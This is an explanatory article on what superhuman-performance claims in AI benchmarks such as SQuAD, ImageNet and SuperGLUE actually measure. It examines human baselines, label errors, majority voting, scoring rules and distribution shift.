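# What claims of superhuman performance in language and vision measure

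## What a superhuman score compares

In artificial intelligence research, a superhuman claim is a statement that a system has scored higher on a test than people did. Companies and universities have regularly made such claims since 2015 about recognising objects in photographs (on the ImageNet test), general language understanding (on the SuperGLUE test), translation, medical scans and professional examinations.

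The test is nearly always a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items with recorded answers and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The recorded answer to an item is called its gold label. The annotators who supply labels may be crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online, trained labellers, or professionals. The scoring rule turns a system's answers into a number, the system's score, and does the same with the answers of a group of people to give the human baseline. The claim is that the system's score is higher than the human baseline. Somebody had to choose the items, the labels, the rule and the people, but newspaper reports of a result leave out most of those choices.

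### A headline from January 2018

In January 2018 the Chinese company Alibaba announced that one of its models had beaten people at reading. The benchmark was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues built from Wikipedia (*SQuAD*, 2016). Each item is a paragraph with a question, and the answer is always a stretch of words copied from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the gold label is "gravity".

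Alibaba's model scored 82.44 and the human baseline was 82.304. Alibaba Cloud quoted the company's chief scientist for language processing on the milestone at which "machines surpass humans in reading comprehension", and a Bloomberg story ran as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The margin is 0.136 of a percentage point. SQuAD's test portion has 9,533 questions, by the count of Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, so the model was ahead by about thirteen questions. (Fortune's readers learned that it had answered more than 100,000. That is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training material.)

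Both numbers are exact-match scores, which count an answer as correct only if it matches a gold label word for word. SQuAD also uses F1, which gives partial credit. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the gold label) and recall (the share of the gold label's words that appear in the answer). If the gold label is "in 1996" and the answer is "1996", the exact-match score is zero, but F1 is two thirds, because precision is 1 and recall is one half. Lecture slides from Stanford (2019) treat F1 as the more reliable and primary measure because it depends less on choosing exactly the span that the annotators chose. The human baseline on F1 was 91.2, and according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), systems first passed it in September 2018. That was eight months after they passed the human baseline on exact match.

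The human score of 82.304 came from crowdworkers in the United States and Canada. Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended a speed of five questions in two minutes and paid $9 an hour, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents a question. They collected at least three answers to each question. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) explains that one worker's answer was then treated as the "human" answer and scored against the others. Under exact match, an answer that matched none of the others counted as a human error, even if it was reasonable. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) gives an example: asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker chose "Edinburgh" and two chose "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score. It also quotes the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg,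 who saw the exercise as a check on the dataset's quality, not a measurement of how well people read.

### Which people

Other people have since taken the same test, with different results. The crowdworkers' F1 score was 90.5 on SQuAD's development set, which researchers use to check systems before the final test. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival benchmark built on CNN articles, reports that two students with near-native English scored 82.0 on SQuAD. Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 of the questions themselves and averaged 95.1, after practising on 500 others and comparing their answers with the gold labels. The three teams may not have used identical sets of reference answers, so perhaps not all of the 13-point spread comes from the people, but it is much larger than the margin in the headline. The best system that Miller and colleagues tested also scored 95.1, on the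 test portion, so in 2020 it roughly matched practised readers.

"Human performance" can refer to several different groups. The most common is typical crowdworkers, who have read a page of instructions and have little incentive to take their time. Beating them is good evidence that a system could replace hired labelling, but weaker evidence for many other claims. A trained labeller has practised for the benchmark and knows its conventions, such as how much detail an answer should include. An expert has professional training and practice in the task itself, as a radiologist has in reading scans, but may never have seen the benchmark's conventions. It also matters whether the baseline is the average expert or the best one. A panel of several people who vote on each answer can be more accurate than any of its members. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative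 sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. That sample would be a sensible baseline for what educated adults can do in general, but it wouldn't settle whether a system outperforms doctors.

When IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov in 1997, its opponent was the reigning world champion and had every reason to try. Declerck and colleagues contrast this with language research, where authors often estimate the human baseline loosely and then treat it as an established level that systems need only beat. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) add that the rules of a game determine who won, so nobody has to judge the result. A system that sorts photographs or sentences into classes can usually be scored only against labels that people wrote, and if people are the standard,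 it is unclear how anything could score above them.

### When the gold label is in doubt

A label error is a gold label that careful review finds to be wrong. For example, Declerck and colleagues found a question in one well-known reading test, about what changes an object's motion, where the candidate answer "Mass of the object" is labeled true and "The object's mass" is labeled false. The Edinburgh question instead shows human label variation, which is disagreement that remains even when all annotators are careful, because an item allows more than one reasonable answer. A parliament sits in a city and also in a building, so either answer is reasonable.

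The remedy for a label error is to correct it and recompute every score, human and machine. In a case of variation, changing the label would only mean picking a side, so it makes more sense to accept several answers, compare a system with the full spread of annotators' votes, or rewrite the question.

Annotator errors and real disagreements are hard to tell apart because they look the same in a table of votes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explain each label they give and later judge whether the explanations hold up. A label that its own author no longer supports counts as an error. Such errors may well be the smaller part of the problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people rated AI-written answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Taste may explain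 some disagreement over ratings, but disagreement over photographs doesn't look like random error either. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that when annotators divide over what a small picture shows, their second-choice votes go to related classes.

### What a majority vote does to the human score

Most benchmark builders handle both problems by majority vote, keeping only the most common answer from several annotators. This works very well for slips, but it also changes the human baseline, which is easiest to see with made-up numbers.

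Take yes/no items that each have a true answer, and annotators who are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Five of them vote. The vote is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.138 + 0.392 + 0.444 ≈ 0.973.

So 97.3% of the gold labels are right. On a yes/no item, an answer matches the gold label when both are right or both are wrong. Another annotator who is also right 85% of the time therefore scores 0.85 × 0.9734 + 0.15 × 0.0266, or 83.1%. A second panel of five, voting in the same way, scores 0.9734² + 0.0266², or 94.8%. A system that is always right scores 97.3%, because it loses a mark wherever the gold label is wrong.

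| Who answers | Truly right | Score against the gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| A system right nine times in ten | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| A panel of five, voting | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| A system that is always right | 100% | 97.3% |

The "human score" changes by 12 points depending on whether the builders score one person or a group's vote. The items, gold labels and people's ability are the same in both cases. The system in the second row scores almost five points above the single person but seven points below the vote.

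Real annotations show a similar pattern. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an AI judge and four people labelled the same 168 images. The judge's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with their majority vote. The 0.73 was higher than the kappa between any two of the people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the same model outputs on the same texts with different human references. The language models generally agree more with the majority of three coders than with each coder individually.

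The made-up example assumes that mistakes are independent and that every item has a true answer, and human label variation breaks both assumptions. Suppose that 60% of careful readers take a sentence one way and 40% the other, and neither reading is wrong. If the label is the majority vote of five readers, it matches the popular reading 68.3% of the time. Over many such items, a system that always gives the popular reading scores 68.3%, while a single careful reader scores 53.7%. The system would count as superhuman by nearly 15 points, although it has only learned which reading most people give and its answers are no more correct than the reader's.

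Where true answers do exist, Xu and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes establish who is more accurate without knowing them. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If being right on an item makes the other annotator no less likely to be right, it follows that the average annotator's true accuracy cannot exceed

U = √(average agreement over all pairs of annotators),

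where the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with himself or herself. For the five annotators above, U is 89.2%. In the other direction, the system's agreement with the voted labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, provided that wherever the vote is wrong the system is likelier to give the true answer than to repeat the mistake. If the lower bound for the system exceeds the upper bound for the people, and there are enough items to rule out luck, the system is better than the average annotator. In the example the perfect system passes, at 97.3%. The system that is right nine times in ten fails, at 87.9%, although it really is better than the average annotator, so the method errs on the side of caution.

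The proviso may not hold for a system trained on labels from the same pool of annotators. Such a system may have learned their shared mistakes, in which case its agreement with the vote overstates its accuracy. Under the assumptions, Xu and colleagues found that some models for judging sentiment and for inference between sentences were, with high probability, already superhuman in 2021. They compared the models with average annotators, so the result doesn't show how the models would compare with a panel or an expert.

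### What the items stand for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A system can outscore people on a test with low construct validity. In the first version of SQuAD, the answer to every question appeared in the accompanying paragraph. If a question begins with "when" and the paragraph contains only one date, anyone can get full marks by copying that date, without understanding anything else. A pattern like this, which gives the right answer without requiring the ability being tested, is called a shortcut.

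Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) observed in *Know What You Don't Know* that systems tended to guess when a paragraph did not contain the answer, so they added unanswerable questions that looked answerable to the benchmark. The gap between people and the best system tested was 5.4 F1 points on the old version and 23.2 on the new one. By March 2019 a system had passed the human baseline on the new version too, so the wider gap did not show a lasting limit on the systems. It did show that the early scores were weaker evidence of reading ability than headlines had assumed.

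*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that we can learn about a human candidate from a test written for people because those who pass it tend to have other abilities as well, and that this correlation may not hold for machines.

The material may also change between the test and the job. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is given in testing or use. Miller and colleagues wrote new SQuAD-style questions about Amazon product reviews, following the original procedure closely. Their own average score fell from 95.1 on Wikipedia passages to 92.1 on the reviews, while that of XLNet, the leading model in their comparison, fell from 95.1 to 81.7. XLNet is long out of date and its scores are no guide to current systems, but in 2020 the Wikipedia score would have been a poor basis for choosing between people and XLNet to answer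 questions about customer reviews.

Judging a superhuman claim requires knowing first which humans it refers to, and whether their score belongs to one person or to a vote. It also requires knowing what conditions they worked under, whether the system worked under the same ones, whose answers the researchers used to mark both, and what work the test is meant to represent. Some of this information is easy to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and where their test differed from the AI's.

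## Recognising objects in photographs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on part of it, and the contest's main task became the standard test of object recognition. A system has to name what is in a photograph, choosing from a list of 1,000 classes. The list includes 590 objects, such as "picket fence" and "syringe", and most of the rest are animals, including 118 breeds of dog.

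To build the test, the organisers searched Flickr and other sites for images of each class, and crowdworkers confirmed which images showed it. The collection has about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images with public labels and 100,000 test images with secret labels. Most published scores come from the validation images.

### Three ways to mark an answer

Every photograph has exactly one gold label, but many show several things. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture with a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground and a picket fence behind them. All five are ImageNet classes, and the gold label is "picket fence".

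Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs on which a system's single answer is the gold label, so "groom" counts as an error here. Top-5 accuracy allows five answers, one of which must be the gold label. The contest used this rule so that a system would not be marked wrong just for naming the groom first, but the rule is too lenient on other photographs. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a system that can recognise a turtle but not its species can list all five and be right on every photograph of a turtle. Multi-label accuracy allows one answer and counts it as correct if it matches any class that reviewers have accepted for that photograph. For a typical model among the 72 that Shankar and colleagues tested, multi-label accuracy was about 9 points above top-1 and 7 points below top-5.

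### The person behind 5.1%

The best-known human baseline on ImageNet is a top-5 error of 5.1%. It comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), in which the contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, compared people with that year's winning system, GoogLeNet. Labellers saw each photograph on a web page beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures per class, and picked five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they did not know which classes were on the list, so the team relied on two people who had practised.

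One labeller practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with an error of 5.1%. The other practised on 100 images and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%. GoogLeNet's error was 6.8% on the first labeller's test images, which was higher than the labeller's, and 5.8% on the second's, which was less than half the labeller's.

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the first labeller's errors by hand and found that 37% were confusions between similar animals, mostly dogs, monkeys, snakes and birds. Another 24% occurred because the labeller had forgotten, or never noticed, that the right class was on the list. Overlooked classes accounted for nearly half of the second labeller's errors. GoogLeNet rarely confused similar breeds (7% of its errors), but it missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and had trouble with photo filters,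 sketches and plush toys. None of the first labeller's errors occurred because an object was too small.

Most of the human errors therefore came from not knowing the list or the breeds, and practice reduces both kinds of error. The 5.1% is one person's error rate after practising on 500 images, so it is a poor measure of how well people see.

### The claim of 2015

In February 2015 four researchers at Microsoft announced a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set, which they had reached by combining six networks. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described this as the first result to surpass human-level performance on the task. The team's best single network had an error of 5.71%, which was worse than the human baseline.

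The margin was 0.16 percentage points. The labeller made about 76 errors on 1,500 images, so two or three more correct answers would have erased it. By the usual formula for sampling error, the labeller's true error rate could be anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so it is unclear from these data whether the six networks were better than even this one person.

Kaiming He and colleagues subtitled their paper "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", but they cautioned that the result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They added that their system still failed on pictures that people find easy. It could tell a coucal from other birds, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights, even with five guesses per picture.

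### Five people with more practice

Shankar and colleagues spent a year making a better comparison. Their five labellers were all co-authors, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and then label thousands of photographs.

Three of the five people first decided which answers to accept. They collected every class that any of the 72 models had predicted for 40,683 photographs, 182,597 predictions in all, and judged each one correct or incorrect. They found more than one correct class for over 18% of the validation images. After a break of several months, all five practised on 3,000 other images, with immediate feedback and drills on groups such as terriers and monkeys. They wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart, and a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest breeds.

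They then labelled 2,000 photographs in 28 days, half from the validation images and half from ImageNetV2, a newer copy of the test. The labellers could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per class, and they typically spent 26 seconds on each photograph. Afterwards the group also reviewed the human answers, mixed with model predictions, so that people could get credit for a correct class that no model had named.

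| Multi-label accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50, an older model | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |

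On the original photographs, the best model scored above two of the five labellers and below the other three. Only the newest models of 2020 came this close. Shankar and colleagues reported that their five labellers scored 3 to 9 points above the models of early 2015, so that year's claim of superhuman performance would have failed against any of them.

Labellers A, B and C had already seen the test photographs while reviewing the models' predictions, which may have raised their scores. D and E had not, and both still scored above the best model, though D only barely. A more important limitation is that all five were unusually motivated and had helped to write the rules, so they are a good baseline for what people can learn to do on ImageNet but not for what people usually do.

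The human labellers still had the most trouble with dogs. All five got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 photographs wrong, and 19 of these showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. On object classes alone, every labeller scored at least 97% and the best scored over 99%, while the best model scored 95%.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, treats the contrast between the 2014 and 2020 studies as a reason to doubt that "human accuracy" is well defined. That may go a little far, since a particular person's score after a particular amount of practice is well defined. But even the scores of these five people, who trained together and used the same guide, ranged over more than five points.

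### New photographs, same classes

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to test whether ImageNet scores would be as high on new images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr in about the same years and giving crowdworkers the original instructions. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

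Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is only about one point. Overfitting was the obvious suspect, since researchers had been tuning models on the same validation images for years. If that were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They actually lost slightly less. On ImageNet the results lay close to the line

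new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a model at 75% fell by about 12 points and a model at 83% by about 11. Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder than the originals. They could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the candidate images.

In the 2020 human trial, the new photographs were harder for the models but not for practised people. Four of the labellers lost less than a point of accuracy on them and one gained half a point, while the models lost 5 to 8. (The multi-label drop is smaller than the top-1 drop, so part of the top-1 drop probably came from marking against a single gold label.) The distribution shift was slight, and the new set had been designed to avoid one.

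It was still enough to change the result of the comparison. The best model beat two of the five labellers on the original photographs but lost to all five on the new ones. In 2020, the answer to whether machines recognised objects as well as trained people therefore depended on which set of Flickr photographs was used. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### Errors that were correct answers

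By 2022 the best models scored above 96% on the multi-label test, and it was no longer clear what their remaining errors were. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues at Google had five reviewers examine all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 photographs. The reviewers debated any new answer on which they were not unanimous. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for an ordinary-looking yellow car. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model was right.

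Of the 676 answers marked as mistakes, 298 (44%) were not clearly wrong, because the model was right, the picture was too unclear to decide, or the gold label was faulty. The panel called about 40% of the remaining 378 major errors, meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

Vasudevan and colleagues then used the corrected labels to mark the 1,000 ImageNet photographs from the 2020 human trial again. Greedy Soups, the best model they examined, scored 98.6%, and labeller E, the best of the five people, scored 97.4%. Most of the model's advantage came from photographs of animals. On object classes labeller E was still ahead, by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one photograph. The panel had looked for overlooked correct answers among the models' mistakes but not among labeller E's, which may favour the models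 slightly, although the 2020 reviewers had already checked the human answers. So by 2022 the superhuman claim held on this test against the best of five well-trained labellers over all 1,000 classes, but the model and the labeller were level on objects.

The model's higher average did not make its errors look human, as the jigsaw puzzle shows. Errors do seem to become less strange as models improve. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorted the errors of more than 900 models and found that a smaller share were severe in models with higher top-1 accuracy.

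### A ceiling made of wrong labels

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) at the Czech Technical University in Prague relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. Seven trained labellers worked through the classes in related groups, defined each class and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. The team found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images for which none of the 1,000 classes is valid. In 33.3% of the images, more than one class is valid. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

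These errors limit what a top-1 score can mean. Volkov and colleagues publish enough detail to calculate the limit, using the 48,114 images that contain at least one valid class. The last column gives their results for EVA-02, the strongest ImageNet model they tested.

| Images | Number | EVA-02 names a valid class |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, gold label right | 28,685 | 96.91% |
| Several valid classes, gold label right | 15,279 | 96.68% |
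| One valid class, gold label wrong | 2,763 | 35.58% |
| Several valid classes, gold label wrong | 1,387 | 29.78% |

The paper does not report the following calculation from these figures. The original label is wrong on 2,763 + 1,387 = 4,150 images. A labeller who makes no mistakes would disagree with the original label on those images, and so could match at most 43,964 of the 48,114 labels, or 91.4%. EVA-02 scores 91.33%, or about 43,943 matches.

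Part of EVA-02's score comes from matching wrong labels. According to the first two rows of the table, it named a valid class on about 42,570 of the images whose gold label is right, so it matched the gold label on at most that many of them. Its other matches, at least 1,370 or so, must be on images whose gold label is wrong. It gave the same wrong answer as the original label on about a third of all the wrongly labelled images.

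The flawless labeller would in fact do much worse than 91.4%, because 15,279 images have several valid classes and only one of them earns the mark. Someone who chose among the valid classes at random would match the gold label on at most half of these images and score no more than about 75.5% overall. Choosing the most prominent object would probably help, but only to a point, since the gold label usually depends on the search query that found the photograph and often isn't the main thing in it. EVA-02 must have chosen the recorded class on at least 13,390 of the 15,279, or 88%. (This is what remains of its 43,943 matches after subtracting the most that it could have scored on the other three rows.)

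A model can do this because it has trained on over a million ImageNet labels produced by the same process. It has learned what the objects look like, which of several objects ImageNet tends to record, and which mistakes its labels tend to contain. A top-1 score near 91% measures all of these together. At that level, a gain of half a point may reflect better recognition or better imitation of the labels, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. A person could not beat such a score just by recognising objects more accurately.

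The same problem understates the accuracy of systems that have not learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels. GPT-5.4, a general vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), matched 72.5% of the original labels but named a valid class on 77.6% of the images. For EVA-02 the two figures are nearly the same. EVA-02 names a valid class on about 97% of the images whose original label is right, so the ceiling on scores comes from the labels rather than the models.

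The ceiling is less certain than its decimals imply. The Prague labellers were not wildlife experts, and the model suggestions they saw while working may have influenced them. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL, a relabelling from 2020, and found that for only 86% of the images do the two agree on whether the gold label is right. The share of decidable gold labels that are wrong is 11.1% according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. Some of the disagreement is presumably human label variation, as with a shoreline that could belong to a lake or to the sea.

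### Hard pictures or wrong labels

When models all score near the top of a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. But a correct answer is also counted as an error when the gold label is wrong. Guo ran 66 ImageNet classifiers on the validation images and collected the 1,892 that all of them missed. Among those that could be judged using ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong gold label. Only 11% were suitable for a harder test, with one object and a correct label.

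The share of wrong labels among images that models fail varies between published tests. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built from photographs that one model could not classify even after zooming in on 324 different crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct. ImageNet-A also began with images that models failed, but people then picked out the clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNetV2, 67% of the 726 images that all 66 classifiers miss have a wrong label. CIFAR-10 is much cleaner overall, and fewer than 1% of its labels contradict the majority of about 50 human votes, but 7 of the 13 images left after the strictest selection are label errors.

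A list of pictures that every model gets wrong is weak evidence that people see something machines can't, until someone has checked the labels and, ideally, tested people on the same pictures.

### Human trials since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated the full 1,000-class trial with people since Shankar and colleagues. The 2022 comparison reused their labellers' answers, and later models can be compared only with the same five people.

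In a smaller trial, described in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), labellers trained on 200 of the classes took a test of pictures chosen to be difficult for models. The paper reports two labellers' scores, 79.5% and 76.7%, both well above those of the models of the time. Another smaller trial, in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), tested 50 people on fragmented pictures from 12 categories.

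*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of robustness. Earlier tests added blur or noise to photographs, but models now train on so much of the web that their training data includes many blurred and noisy pictures. The team therefore invented six distortions that are very rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers. Nineteen students sorted 11,400 pictures into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", with only seconds to look at each picture.

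The best model did far better than the best person on three of the distortions and about as well on the other three. People still beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. The comparison takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each distortion. The larger pool favours the models, but not by enough to explain the larger gaps. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. The test has 16 classes and doesn't require telling a terrier from a spaniel, so the models' lead here, unlike on ImageNet, doesn't come from distinguishing more dog breeds.

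## General language understanding tests

SQuAD tests a single skill, finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which researchers released in 2018, combines nine existing language tasks and averages the results into one score. One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and another is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In May 2019, as systems approached the human baseline, many of the same researchers released a harder successor, SuperGLUE. The best-known claims of superhuman language understanding are about SuperGLUE.

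### The human score on GLUE

The human baseline on GLUE is 87.1. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) obtained it from crowdworkers who read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples of each task. For each task, five workers answered each of up to 500 items, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. BERT, then one of the strongest language models, scored 80.5. By July 2019 another system had reached 88.4.

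Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative, and one task allows a direct check. The crowdworkers scored 66.4 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, while five linguistics PhD students, voting in the same way, had scored 71.3.

The crowdworkers trailed the machines most when judging whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates, with an F1 score of 59.5 to BERT's 72.1. Nangia and Bowman had found it hard to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, whereas BERT could learn the labelling conventions from the 364,000 labelled pairs it was trained on. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, its F1 score fell to 55.8, so most of its lead came from having seen far more labelled pairs.

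They also rescored humans and BERT on only the items where all five workers agreed. The human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Some of that growth is automatic, because dropping the items that divided the workers removes many of those they got wrong. But the Quora task was among those where the human score rose most, which fits the suspicion that unclear instructions had held people back.

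### Eight tasks and one average

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) collected about 30 task proposals for *SuperGLUE*. They wanted tasks that a computer could mark and that most college-educated English speakers could solve, but that were beyond the systems of the time. They tried the candidates on BERT and crowdworkers, and dropped several on which BERT beat people or came close. On one test of paraphrases, for example, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. People had a clear lead on the remaining tasks, so the initial gap of nearly 20 points overstates how far behind systems were on language tasks in general.

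In COPA, one of the eight tasks, the system picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. For example, it has to decide whether "My body cast a shadow over the grass" was caused by the sun rising or by someone cutting the grass. In WiC, it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two phrases. "Board", for instance, has different meanings in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". BoolQ pairs yes/no questions that people typed into Google with passages from Wikipedia. One question is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. The passage says that Coca-Cola bottles it, so the answer is no.

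SuperGLUE also has two diagnostic tests, which bring the number of results to ten, but the official average leaves them out. Three of the eight tasks have two scores each, so the first step is to average each pair. The eight task scores then count equally. For people the sum is

(89.0 + 97.35 + 100 + 66.85 + 91.5 + 93.6 + 80.0 + 100) / 8 ≈ 89.8.

Wang and colleagues weighted the tests equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. As a result, each question in a small test affects the average more than each question in a large one. WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, has 146 test items and BoolQ has 3,245, so one WSC item affects the average as much as about 22 BoolQ questions.

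### Passing 89.8

Google's T5 model scored 89.3, within half a point of the human average, which Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* called a near-human score. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), which Microsoft's researchers later updated with the result, a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021, and a combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3 a day later. Microsoft's single model thus passed the human average a week before Google's system, although Endicott's news report, *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, treats Google's as the first to do so. The single model's lead over the human average, calculated from the task scores, was about 0.09 points, roughly what one more correct WSC pronoun adds to the overall score.

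Microsoft (2021) announced the result on 6 January under the headline "Microsoft DeBERTa surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark", specifying that this referred to the average score. Microsoft called the result a milestone toward general AI, but said the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration. Google had not yet explained how its system worked, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

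Microsoft was right to specify the average, because the combined DeBERTa system trailed people on five of the eight tasks. It led by 1.4 points on BoolQ, by 2.8 on ReCoRD (filling in a missing name from a news story) and by 9.1 on MultiRC (marking each of several candidate answers to a question about a paragraph as true or false). Without MultiRC, people would have had the higher average, 93.1 to 92.3.

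Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, object to the plain average. They used the geometric mean, which gives more weight to poor results, and people came out ahead of DeBERTa by 88.7 to 87.6. But they also included the two diagnostics, on which people were well ahead. With all ten results, people lead on the plain average too, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa leads even on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1. Adding the diagnostics, rather than changing the average, therefore put people first.

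### Who the people were

In the 2023 paper that supplied several of the SQuAD details above, Declerck and colleagues traced the human score on every SuperGLUE task to its source. The 89.8 came from several groups of people. Wang and colleagues took four of the human scores from earlier papers and hired crowdworkers for the other tasks and the diagnostics.

Wang and colleagues hired crowdworkers who practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the test. Five workers answered each item, and their majority vote was the human answer. They earned an average of $23.75 an hour. For RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another, Wang and colleagues reused the GLUE result, also a majority vote of five workers, who were paid about $17 an hour. The ReCoRD score came from 2,257 crowdworkers paid about $3.60 an hour. The MultiRC score came from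 a vote of four native speakers, whose pay is unpublished. The WiC score is an average rather than a vote. Four people each judged 100 pairs of phrases without a dictionary, and their scores ranged from 79% to 82%.

Machines lead humans by the most on MultiRC and ReCoRD, where the human workers' pay was unknown or very low. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may have lowered the human scores. This is plausible, but two tasks are too few to test it, and the well-paid workers on BoolQ also scored below the systems.

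The table shows the human scores beside the best result by any of the five leading systems when Declerck and colleagues wrote their paper. For tasks with two scores, it shows the first.

| Task | Items people answered | Items in the full test | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 100 | 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB (is the writer committed to a claim?) | 100 | 250 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
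| COPA (cause or effect) | 100 | 500 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC (true and false answers) | 166 | 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (missing names) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE (does a statement follow?) | 500 | 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (same meaning?) | 300 | 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 146 | 146 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Broad diagnostic | 100 | 1,104 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| Gender diagnostic | 100 | 356 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

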